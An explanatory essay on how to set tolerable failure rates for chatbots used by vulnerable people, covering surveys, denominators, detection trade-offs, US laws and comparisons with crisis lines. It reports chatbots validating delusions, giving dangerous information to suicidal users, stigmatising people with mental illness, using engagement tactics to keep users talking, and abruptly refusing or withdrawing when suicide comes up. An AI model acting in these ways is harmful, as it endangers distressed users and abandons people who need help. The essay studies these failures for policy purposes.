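# What failure rates are tolerable when chatbots serve vulnerable people

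## What a tolerable failure rate means

Many people tell chatbots about panic attacks, loneliness and thoughts of suicide, and no chatbot answers every such message well. A tolerable failure rate is the share of bad answers that a company may accept and still deploy a system, or that a regulator may accept and still allow it. The threshold is the rate above which the system should be kept off the market or withdrawn.

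A tolerable failure rate is hard to state because "failure" can mean a bad reply or an injured person, and the rate can change by a factor of thousands depending on the denominator.

### Products and the people who use them

Vulnerable people use three kinds of chatbot. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, handles any task. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, acts as a friend, partner or fictional character. A therapy chatbot, such as Wysa, provides mental-health support. These categories overlap in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, points out that general assistants talk in a humanlike tone, recall earlier questions and often do not steer away from emotional subjects, so they raise much the same issues as companion chatbots. According to the *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20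 November 2026 from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Food and Drug Administration has not authorised any chatbot for mental-health care, including those presented as therapy.

Use is nevertheless common, especially among the young. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2%, or about 8.2 million nationwide, had used a chatbot for mental-health advice. GAO also reports a figure of nearly one-fifth for that age group in 2025. A similar survey a year earlier had found 13.1%, according to RAND's summary of the study, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). In the 2025 survey, about as many people, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Some 63% of the chatbot users had told nobody, so no parent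 or clinician was in a position to notice a bad answer.

Estimates for other groups vary a great deal, and much of the variation seems to come from the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults *ever* use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026), which began polling US adults the day after Pew's survey closed, found that 16% had sought mental-health information or advice from AI in *the past year*. A past-year figure cannot exceed an "ever" figure, so the two polls must have measured different things (looking up symptoms counts for KFF and may not feel like "emotional support"). In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for "emotional purposes" within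 a year, and 4% did so daily. Yet when Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey from early 2025 in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, only 2.7% of 24,132 school pupils in England reported using AI for mental-health support. They suspect that their estimate is more conservative because the questionnaire listed AI as one source of help among many, from websites to specialist services. These differences make it hard to know how many people a given failure rate affects.

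A vulnerable user is someone more likely than most to be harmed by a bad response, because of age, illness, crisis or dependence. The Congressional Research Service names minors and older adults. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, describes a testing framework that simulates users with depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania and insecure attachment, and suggests adding eating disorders, body dysmorphia and neurodivergence.

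Such people also appear to use chatbots for support more than others do. After adjusting for other characteristics, Okechukwu and colleagues found that the English pupils who had ever self-harmed had 1.39 times the odds of using AI for support, and those who were often lonely had 1.58 times the odds. In the American survey, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of using it compared with the rest. The people who have emotional conversations with a chatbot are therefore not a random sample of the public, and a safety record from average users will probably make the system look safer than it is.

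### Kinds of failure

The most obvious failure is giving dangerous information, such as details that would help someone hurt themselves or hide an eating disorder. A chatbot can also miss a disclosure. Few people announce a crisis in one clear sentence, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledges that the signals can be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in ordinary talk. A system that assesses each message separately may miss them.

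Endorsing delusions is a more gradual failure. One benchmark that Morrin and colleagues describe scores each reply 0 for grounding the user in reality, 1 for perpetuating the false belief and 2 for amplifying it. They also describe a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared at several points to validate his belief that she had poisoned him. Feeding dependence is even harder to detect in any single reply. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 study in which several chatbots responded to users' goodbyes with tactics that kept the conversation going.

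A chatbot can also fail by withdrawing from someone in distress. Many chatbots stop abruptly when suicide comes up, and a developer may well count that as a safe outcome. Morrin and colleagues compare it to a psychotherapist walking out of the room. Their evidence is indirect. In psychotherapy, early or imposed endings are associated with poorer outcomes, and on crisis lines a dropped call can interrupt someone who is calming down. They concede that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. But a developer that makes its chatbot refuse more readily will give out less dangerous information and abandon more people. If it counts only the dangerous information as failure, its failure rate will fall while users may be no safer.

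### Failure, harm and residual risk

A failure is a response, or a missing response, that falls short of a stated safety standard, whether or not anyone is hurt. The company behind the chatbot often writes that standard. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for example, counts responses that "fall short of our desired behavior". A stricter standard would give a higher failure rate for the same conversations.

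The harm rate is how often people are injured, get worse or die because of failures, and it can change independently of the failure rate. A failure may cause no harm because the user ignores a terrible answer or was never at risk. A person can also deteriorate even though every reply would pass inspection. Morrin and colleagues list compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and a gradual narrowing of attention around the chatbot, none of which requires an unsafe sentence. If the safety standard applies only to individual replies, the failure rate in such a case is zero.

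Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. The layers of safeguards are the model's training, separate software that scans for signs of danger, and crisis referral, which means pointing the user to a crisis line, an emergency service or other human help. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel reports in *Chatbot Safety* that the company Slingshot examined 20,000 real conversations with its therapy chatbot, Ash. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's conversations) flagged 800 of them as high-risk for suicide or self-harm. Ash's own scanning software had caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed that 80 were high-risk. Ash had given a suitable crisis response in 77 of those 80. In the remaining three, the software had not flagged the conversation and Ash had not given a suitable response.

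Those three cases could be an undercount, because Insel notes that the judge may have missed some dangerous conversations, which then never reached a clinician. If ten of the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag were also mishandled, the count would more than quadruple. People can also remain at risk after a suitable response. Insel knows of only one study of whether people act on crisis referrals. About a third of the people in it said that they would, and Insel suspects that far fewer actually made contact.

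### What to divide by

The failure rate depends on what the three failures are divided by. Insel divides by the 800 flagged conversations and gets 0.38%. Dividing by all 20,000 conversations gives 0.015%. But 264 of the 800 turned out on reading not to be high-risk, so a better denominator might be the remaining 536, which gives 0.56%. All three rates are correct, and the largest is 37 times the smallest.

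The gap is much wider for a general assistant, because most of its traffic has nothing to do with mental health. A hypothetical chatbot in a country of 10 million people has a million users, who hold 100 million conversations and receive a billion responses in a year. Ten thousand of the users are at risk, and each has five exchanges a year in which a bad answer could matter. The chatbot fails in 2% of these 50,000 risky exchanges, which makes 1,000 failures. For simplicity, each failure occurs in a different conversation and affects a different person.

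| Denominator | Number in the year | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Conversations | 100,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Members of the public | 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risky exchanges | 50,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Users at risk | 10,000 | 1 in 10 |

A company could truthfully advertise this system as 99.9999% safe per response, even though it will fail one in ten of its suicidal users within the year, as a clinician could truthfully warn. The per-response figure also improves whenever more people use the chatbot for recipes, although nothing has changed for anyone at risk. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports real figures with the same effect. OpenAI estimates that signs of problems such as psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users but in only 0.01% of messages. A threshold without a denominator is therefore close to meaningless, and the last two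 rows of the table are the informative ones for protecting vulnerable users.

### Misses and false alarms

A system that tries to recognise people at risk can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to recognise or act on real risk. A false alarm is a crisis response to someone who is not at risk, such as a novelist researching a chapter.

Sensitivity is the share of risky cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. Ash's scanning software caught 456 of the 536 high-risk conversations, a sensitivity of about 85%, assuming that all 456 were really high-risk and that the judge missed none. Its specificity cannot be calculated from Insel's numbers, because nobody counted how often the software flagged conversations that the judge considered harmless.

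For any given detector, raising sensitivity tends to lower specificity. A developer can reach 100% sensitivity by treating every user as suicidal, but specificity is then zero and the chatbot is useless. Because people at risk are a small minority of users, even a small loss of specificity can produce more false alarms than there are true cases. A limit on misses alone does not restrict these false alarms.

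### From failures to harm

The step from a failure rate to the number of people hurt takes one multiplication:

expected harms = users at risk × risky exchanges per user × failure rate × chance that a failure leads to harm

or, in symbols, *H* = *N* × *k* × *f* × *h*. In the invented example, *N* is 10,000, *k* is 5 and *f* is 0.02, which gives the 1,000 failures. If one failure in 1,000 leads to serious harm, the chatbot seriously harms one person a year. If one in 20 does, it harms 50. The failure rate is identical in both cases, and it is hard to imagine a regulator treating them alike.

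The relation is exact only when all four numbers describe the same exchanges. In practice people take *f* from a laboratory test and *N* from a survey, and the test may not resemble real use. Morrin and colleagues observe that many safety tests last one to five turns, whereas harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. A value of *f* from short tests will then be too low for users in long conversations, who matter most here.

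Of the four terms, researchers know least about *h*. Surveys give a range for *N*, companies could count *k* from their own logs, and anybody with access to a chatbot can roughly estimate *f*. Measuring *h* requires finding out what happened to people after the conversation ended, which a transcript does not contain. Two users can write nearly the same words in very different states of mind. Morrin and colleagues add, from clinical experience, that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while others with wildly disordered thoughts may endanger nobody. They propose that clinicians report suspected cases and that consenting patients donate their transcripts, which researchers could link to hospital admissions and self-harm records.

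Even good records would not settle whether a chatbot caused the harm. With so many people in distress talking to chatbots, some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot writes. According to a somewhat dated National Academy of Sciences report that Insel cites, about half of people who die by suicide are already under psychiatric or psychological care, and few would conclude that the care causes these deaths. So *h* should include only the harm that a better answer would have prevented. Measuring that harm requires comparing the chatbot with something else, and people disagree about whether that should be a trained counsellor, another product or no help at all.

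They also disagree about the threshold and hold five competing views. Some think certain failures, such as giving a suicidal person dangerous information, are unacceptable however rare they are. Others think a chatbot must do at least as well as a trained crisis worker. A third group would allow a system whose benefits exceed its remaining risk. A fourth, stricter group wants a fixed limit on harm, no matter how much the system benefits other users. The fifth group distrusts all numerical limits and would have the law impose duties on companies, such as testing, monitoring and repairing their systems, and judge companies by whether they fulfilled those duties.

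## The view that some failures allow no tolerable rate

Some legislators, regulators and researchers think that no rate is low enough for the worst failures, such as encouraging a suicidal person to die. Most of them conclude that companies should keep certain chatbots away from certain people altogether. People tend to move in this way from arguing about failures to legislating about products, but the move needs a further argument. A rule against a failure makes every dangerous answer an offence but leaves the chatbot on the market, whereas a rule against a product removes the chatbot even if it has never given a dangerous answer.

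### The case for prohibition

Death is irreversible, whereas a company can correct a chatbot's bad tax advice or pay compensation for it. When US senators debated a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, Richard Blumenthal called the issue "a matter of life or death", the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia legislator who was drafting a ban on AI therapy, gave a similar reason in the Ohio House's *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots*: "We have to get it right because the consequences are so great." On this view, the normal practice of releasing software and then fixing what goes wrong uses vulnerable people as test subjects.

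Even a small failure rate can also affect many people when a system is widely used. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single Character.AI persona called "Licensed CBT Therapist" had accumulated nearly 20 million chats. If one in 10,000 of those chats contained a dangerous reply, that would be nearly 2,000 chats. A careless therapist can harm only their own clients, but a flaw in a model can recur with everyone who writes something similar.

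Vulnerable users may also be unable to consent to the risk. Moore and colleagues include informed consent among the standards of good therapy they drew from professional guidelines, and they note that people with delusions, mania or suicidal thoughts may have little insight into their own state. A person in that condition, or a 14-year-old, who clicks "accept" has hardly agreed to a small chance of a reply that pushes them towards death.

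Prohibitionists do not want the company to choose the threshold, because the company earns the money while the user bears the danger. Senator Josh Hawley said that "no amount of profit justifies the destruction" of families, according to Medill (2026), a student news service. Moore and colleagues write that developers rarely enforce their own rules against using their models as therapists, because they could lose users if they did.

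The points about death and scale also apply to benefits, which weakens them. If a chatbot talks some people out of suicide, as a number of Replika users say it did for them, a ban could also lead to deaths. The points about consent and about who gains and who bears the risk seem stronger. Societies let adults take up dangerous sports, but they seldom let a company profit from exposing people to a risk of death that those people are in no position to accept. One exception is that doctors treat unconscious patients, who cannot consent, because the treatment is likely to help. Whether a chatbot is likely to help has to be settled by evidence.

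### The evidence for precaution

Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, asked whether a language model could safely replace a therapist. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and four versions of Meta's Llama. To help the models perform as well as possible, the team gave them standing instructions that summarised ten clinical guidelines and manuals.

One experiment measured stigma by giving each model 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles, and asking 14 questions about each person, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with them. On the main stigma questions, GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. No model showed stigma towards people with ordinary troubles. The researchers concede that questionnaire answers may not predict how a model treats a user, so this is rather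 indirect evidence of danger.

Their test of unsafe replies is more relevant. A psychiatrist on the team helped write ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. Each message had a yes-or-no grading question, such as whether the reply gave information that a suicidal user could use. GPT-4o graded the models' replies after two team members had checked its grading on 100 of them.

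| Who replied | Appropriate replies |
|---|---|
| 16 human therapists | 93% |
| GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models, all symptoms | below 80% |
| The models, suicidal thoughts | around 80% |
| GPT-4o and the largest Llama, delusions | about 45% |
| Five commercial therapy chatbots, all symptoms | around 50% |

These figures cover replies to messages that the researchers designed to be hard, so they do not give the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong. The commercial results are also very imprecise, because each commercial chatbot answered only ten messages. Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, came last with around 40% good answers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Moore and colleagues also limit their claims to systems like those of April 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since.

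A rule that tolerated no failures would disqualify the human therapists too, because only 93% of their replies were appropriate. Moore and colleagues argue that when a technology's dangers are hard to predict and the stakes are this high, the developer should have to show that it is safe. They call for "precautionary restrictions" in the meantime, but they do not ask for a failure rate of zero. They support less risky uses, such as training therapists or helping people find one.

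They also raise an objection that improving the models would not resolve. They think therapy depends on a relationship with someone who has an identity and something at stake, and that a language model has neither. But a chatbot could lack both and still be safe and mildly useful, so this seems to be more a reason not to call the product therapy than a reason not to allow it.

### Laws that ban instead of measuring

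Several US legislatures have chosen to prohibit products or features, and none of the measures below contains a failure rate.

| Measure | What it prohibits | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 per violation | In force since 1 August 2025 |
| Nevada AB 406 | Offering AI built to provide mental-health care, or claiming that AI can provide it | Up to $15,000 per violation | In force since 1 July 2025 |
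| New York S9051B | Twelve kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature for under-18s | Up to $25,000 per violation | Signed 28 October 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Federal GUARD Act | Companion chatbots for under-18s | Criminal penalties for sexual conduct with minors or soliciting them to commit self-harm or violence | Approved by a Senate committee, not law |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health". Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions independently or detect emotions. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. Mario Treto, who heads the state's licensing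 department, argued in Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals". The act is an extension of licensing. It also bars unlicensed humans, even those with flawless records, so a chatbot's failure rate does not affect whether it is allowed. The ban on detecting mental states may even work against safety, because it seems to stop a therapist from using software that scans a client's messages for suicide risk.

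The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is narrower in one respect, because it covers only systems "specifically programmed" to provide care that would count as professional if a human gave it. It probably does not cover a general assistant that discusses depression with a user, as long as the company does not present the assistant as a source of professional care. Self-help products are exempt on a similar condition. The law also forbids public schools from using AI to perform the mental-health duties of counsellors, psychologists and social workers.

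Five more states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Colorado, Maine and Vermont prohibit AI therapy, and Rhode Island's law takes effect in January 2027. Tennessee forbids only systems that present themselves as qualified mental-health professionals.

California's AB 1064 was the proposal closest to a zero-failure rule for minors. As Rogers (2026) explains, it would have let companies offer a companion chatbot to a minor only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child. Any language model might foreseeably write something harmful at some point, so the standard would have worked as a ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2025 and instead signed SB 243, which requires crisis protocols.

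New York's law bans certain chatbot features for minors but does not ban minors from using chatbots. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) lists flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot is a real person among the forbidden behaviours. *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the bill's text, adds any output that promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm or disordered eating "at any point in a conversation". One such reply to a minor is a violation, however many good replies surround it. A company that does not check ages may not offer the features to anyone. The law exempts chatbots used solely inside a business, as well as those used solely for customer service or for research or technical assistance, provided they cannot discuss anything else.

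Some of the twelve prohibitions could increase misses. Bot Mutiny summarises them as barring a chatbot from using health information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session, and from asking unsolicited questions about the minor's emotions. A teenager whose despair builds over a week would have to disclose it again each day. The attorney general's regulations may soften these prohibitions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined.

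Elsewhere, bans have mostly failed. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills up to June 2026, records a New York ban on companions for minors on social media platforms, but a Minnesota bill to keep minors off chatbots entirely failed. Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors’ Privacy in 2026* (2026) lists nine other states that signed laws on minors' use of companions during the year. Public Citizen classes most of these laws as protection from "extreme harms", which is less restrictive than a ban.

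The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Senator Hawley's GUARD Act on 30 April 2026. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office, describes the products the bill would ban as companions that "simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions". The think tank ITIF objects, in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), that many companions benefit minors as tutors or coaches and that the bill leaves parents no say. In June, the House of Representatives passed a much milder package, by 267 votes to 117, that would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).

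### Never events

Hospitals have a category for failures that are officially unacceptable. Kenneth Kizer, then head of the National Quality Forum, a US body that sets health-care standards, introduced the term "never event" in 2001 for shocking errors such as operating on the wrong limb. The Forum's list also includes cases in which a patient in the care of a health-care facility dies by suicide or is seriously injured by self-harm.

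In the term "never event", the word "never" describes how hospitals and insurers respond to the event, not how often it happens. When one occurs, the hospital is expected to report it, investigate the cause and change its procedures, and some insurers refuse to pay for the care involved. Hospitals in England still report hundreds of never events a year. No one takes the label as proof that the rate is zero, or thinks operating theatres should close because it isn't.

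A regulator could draw up a similar list for chatbots. It might include encouraging suicide, or giving dangerous information to someone who has disclosed an intention to die. The company would have to report and investigate each known case and fix what went wrong. The regulator could then treat every such failure as morally unacceptable while acknowledging that failures still happen.

The analogy is weaker in two ways. A surgical team usually finds out that it has operated on the wrong knee, but a bad conversation can go unnoticed by anyone except the user. Hospitals can often point to a barrier that should have worked, such as counting the swabs before closing a wound, while developers have no equally dependable barrier for a long conversation with a language model. A company might investigate each case honestly and still have more of them, and the regulator would then have to set a threshold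 for how many never events are too many.

### Whether anyone can verify zero

No test can show that a failure rate is zero. Suppose a tester runs *n* independent risky exchanges and sees no failures. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate *f* compatible with this result solves (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be about 1 in 3,300. In the invented country with 50,000 risky exchanges a year, that would mean 15 failures a year. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a year would take about 150,000 clean tests, all resembling real use, and the tester would have to start again whenever the company changed the model.

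A prohibitionist can answer that a company should not release a chatbot it cannot show to be safe. That position is consistent, but the same test would also rule out every therapist and helpline volunteer.

A better reply is that a product ban does not require anyone to verify that a chatbot never fails. An inspector in Illinois only has to establish that a company is offering AI therapy. But this means the law cannot distinguish a good chatbot from a bad one. *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* points out that the two bans also cover models that developers have fine-tuned and shown to follow accepted clinical practice. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that Nevada may be denying its residents a safe and effective treatment. Neither statute has a procedure for developers to earn permission by presenting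 evidence. Adding one would better fit the precautionary argument, which puts the burden of proof on developers and so presumably allows them to meet it.

### Where the users would go

The other main objection is that banning one kind of chatbot will not stop people from talking to others. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, warned that New York's bill could push minors towards foreign or grey-market companions. An adult in Nevada would more likely turn to a general assistant, which the state's therapy ban hardly affects. Ohio House notes that the teenage suicides Maldonado cited in support of such a ban involved *nontherapeutic* chatbots, which a law aimed at therapy products might not have reached.

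Prohibitionists could reply that the substitute, a general-purpose assistant, may be no worse. GPT-4o did better than the commercial therapy chatbots in Moore and colleagues' tests, but its instructions included clinical guidelines, which greatly improved the models' results. An ordinary user's assistant may have no comparable instructions.

They could also widen the ban, roughly as New York has done. Its definition is not limited to products sold as companions, and its exemptions are narrow, so it may well cover general assistants, although no court has ruled on this. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered homework tools and shopping assistants. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. If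 the rules leave out general assistants and displaced users then move to them, the industry will be partly responsible.

How serious the objection is depends on the share *s* of risky exchanges that moves to a substitute and on the substitute's failure rate *g*. The ban reduces failures only when *s* × *g* is smaller than the failure rate of the banned product. If a banned chatbot fails in 2% of risky exchanges and the substitute fails in 4%, the ban leaves the number of failures unchanged at *s* = 50%. If a smaller share moves, the ban reduces failures even though the substitute fails twice as often. New York's law may let researchers estimate *s* from January 2027 by comparing what teenagers use there with what they use in neighbouring states.

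## The view that a chatbot must match a trained crisis worker

Suicide helpline staff sometimes make terrible mistakes, but hardly anyone wants to close the helplines. Some people infer that society already accepts a certain rate of human error with suicidal people and should accept the same rate from chatbots. The human failure rate would then be the threshold, and any chatbot that exceeded it would stay off the market.

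This view replaces an arbitrary limit on failures with a failure rate that researchers can measure. It also holds chatbots and people to the same standard, since a bad answer from a volunteer does a suicidal person no less damage than one from a chatbot. The Food and Drug Administration has proposed a similar comparator, the "median clinician". Crisis lines are a good source for the rate because they publish their standards and have let researchers listen to calls.

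### How crisis lines define good work

The 988 Lifeline is a US network of more than 200 independently run crisis centres that answer calls, texts and online chats. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency, oversees the network, and a non-profit, Vibrant Emotional Health, administers it.

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation and to carry out a safety assessment if the person has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days. The assessment covers four things that *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) set out for the network: the desire to die, the capability to act on it, the intention to do so, and whatever holds the person back, such as ties to other people. Desire alone is a weak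 sign of immediate danger because so many distressed callers feel it.

If someone is at imminent risk or has already begun an attempt, the counsellor must seek their cooperation and take the least invasive step that will keep them safe. Sending emergency services without consent is a last resort. A supervisor must be available at all hours and must review every emergency dispatch, ideally within 72 hours. The policy also calls for "active engagement", which 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) defines as deliberately building an alliance with the person so that they and the counsellor can work on safety together.

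Most of the numbers come from two other documents. SAMHSA's *Saving Lives in America* (2024) is a quality plan for the whole service, and 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) lists what a centre needs to join.

| Requirement | Number attached |
|---|---|
| Speed | 95% of answered contacts within 20 seconds, 90% within 15 |
| People who disconnect before anyone answers | Under 5% of contacts |
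| Contacts passed to national backup centres | Under 10% |
| Monitoring | Each centre reviews 0.5% to 3% of its conversations a month |
| Counsellors' quality scores | 90% of counsellors score at least 70% each month |
| Follow-up with people who are currently suicidal | Two conversations offered, at least three attempts at contact |
| Asking about suicide | Every conversation, with no stated allowance for omissions |
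| Safety assessment, least invasive intervention | None |
| Accreditation and training | None for the quality of conversations |

The network therefore sets numerical limits on waiting and on low-scoring counsellors, but none on the share of suicidal people whom counsellors may misjudge or leave without help. Reviewers use a form to rate several aspects of a conversation, so a counsellor could presumably score well overall after leaving out something vital, and a quality score of 70% does not mean that 30% of callers get a bad answer.

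The network already uses the hospital category of "never events", which SAMHSA applies to serious, preventable errors that could injure or kill someone seeking help. One such error can put a centre on an improvement plan, and the centre may lose its place in the network if it does not improve. A centre that learns that someone who contacted it has died or been severely harmed must also report this within 24 hours, even if the counsellor followed every rule.

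Accreditation offers limited assurance of a crisis centre's quality. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the network that became 988, reported in *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010) that the main accrediting body did not check on centres after certifying them. When the network surveyed its 130 centres in 2007 and 2008, 99% said they sent help to callers at imminent risk who refused it, but only 36% monitored their workers for quality.

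### How often crisis workers fail

In *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), Mishara and colleagues report silently monitoring 2,611 calls to 14 US centres. They analysed what the helper did and how the caller's mood changed in 1,431 crisis calls. Helpers did not ask about suicide in 723 of these (50.5%). In 159 calls, the helper knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a method, but helpers asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was already under way.

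*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), a review of 33 studies, reports that 15.6% of 1,431 crisis calls fell below the researchers' minimum standards. The shortcomings included a lack of empathy or respect. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. That is about 1 in 360 calls, although so small a count is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 140.

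The researchers judged that a suicide attempt was clearly in progress in 33 calls. Helpers sent emergency services in six of them, and in eight others the caller stopped or put off the attempt. Neither happened in the other 19, and one helper hung up on a caller who had apparently lost consciousness. The researchers could not find out what happened afterwards, so some of these callers may have been in less danger than they seemed. But the researchers were alarmed enough to ask their ethics committee for permission to break confidentiality, and they called for help themselves in two cases.

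The monitoring that 988 now requires would rarely catch the worst failures. Suppose a centre holds 2,000 conversations a month and one in 360 contains a reply encouraging the person to die. That makes five or six a month. A centre that reviews a random 3% of its conversations would find one about every six months, and a centre that reviews 0.5% would find one about every three years. The human failure rate for the most dangerous replies is therefore uncertain, because the crisis lines' routine checks cover too few conversations to measure it.

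Missed cases are easier to estimate. Joiner and colleagues describe a study of eight crisis lines that had agreed to use a standard risk assessment. The centres classed 1,085 callers as suicidal and 1,617 as in crisis but not suicidal. Researchers later reached 801 of the second group, and 52 (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called. Of those 52, 27 said they had told the crisis worker. If 6.5% of the whole second group were suicidal, the centres missed about 105 people and recognised 1,085, a sensitivity of 91%. The scanning software of the therapy chatbot Ash had a sensitivity of about 85%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the crisis-line figure relies on callers' reports of their own thoughts, while the Ash figure relies on clinicians and an LLM judge reading transcripts.

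Better-qualified people also make such errors. Joiner and colleagues cite studies in which mental-health professionals and primary-care physicians failed to assess suicide risk properly. Even a perfect assessment would not predict who will die. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die over a couple of years. A fair comparison should therefore count omitted questions and bad replies as failures, but not every unforeseen death.

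### Whether training and newer standards helped

Gould and colleagues' 2013 trial is the best evidence on whether better training reduces these failures. Lifeline centres received Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a course in talking with suicidal people, at different times, so the researchers could compare trained counsellors with those still waiting for the course. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. According to Hoffberg and colleagues, callers who spoke to trained counsellors had 1.74 times the odds of becoming less suicidal during the call and 1.35 times the odds of becoming more hopeful. Multiplying the odds by 1.74 would raise a 30% chance to about 43%.

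The training made counsellors more helpful to talk to, and they were also more likely to explore a caller's reasons for living. But they were no more likely to ask about suicide plans, preparations, intent or earlier attempts.

By 2014, counsellors were asking callers about suicide more often, at least within the Lifeline network. Researchers who monitored 241 calls to ten Californian hotlines found that counsellors at Lifeline centres asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. They asked about past attempts in only 27%, although guidelines that RAND describes recommended asking every caller.

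More recent figures cover access better than quality. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that 988 centres answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, with state rates ranging from 57% to 100%. From July 2022 to September 2025, monthly answer rates ranged from about 82% to 100% for texts and 70% to 99% for chats. In the worst month, the average wait for a text reply exceeded 12 minutes. One official goal was for local centres to answer more than 90% of texts and chats by September 2026, but the network's administrator told GAO that it did not expect every centre to do so. This goal was a target for improvement, and missing it did not automatically close a centre.

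Unanswered calls complicate the comparison, because a chatbot replies at once to everyone. If 10% of callers never get through and 15.6% of answered calls fall short, about 24% of callers go without acceptable help. This is only an illustration, because the two figures are some twenty years apart and some callers hang up because they have changed their minds. On these figures, a chatbot that fails in 20% of conversations would do worse than the crisis line if we count only answered calls, but better if we count everyone who sought help.

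The benefit of an acceptable call is even less certain. All nine studies of telephone lines in the review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found that suicidal distress fell after calls, but the effects tend to be small. In a study of calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec, suicidal urgency fell in 16% of calls, did not change in 76% and rose in about 8%. Hoffberg and colleagues rated most of the 33 studies in their review as having a high risk of bias, partly because many excluded the callers in greatest danger. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* reports that no study has shown that hotlines reduce a community's suicide rate. Even if a chatbot matched a crisis worker on every measured behaviour, that would not show how many deaths either prevents.

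### Models compared with professionals

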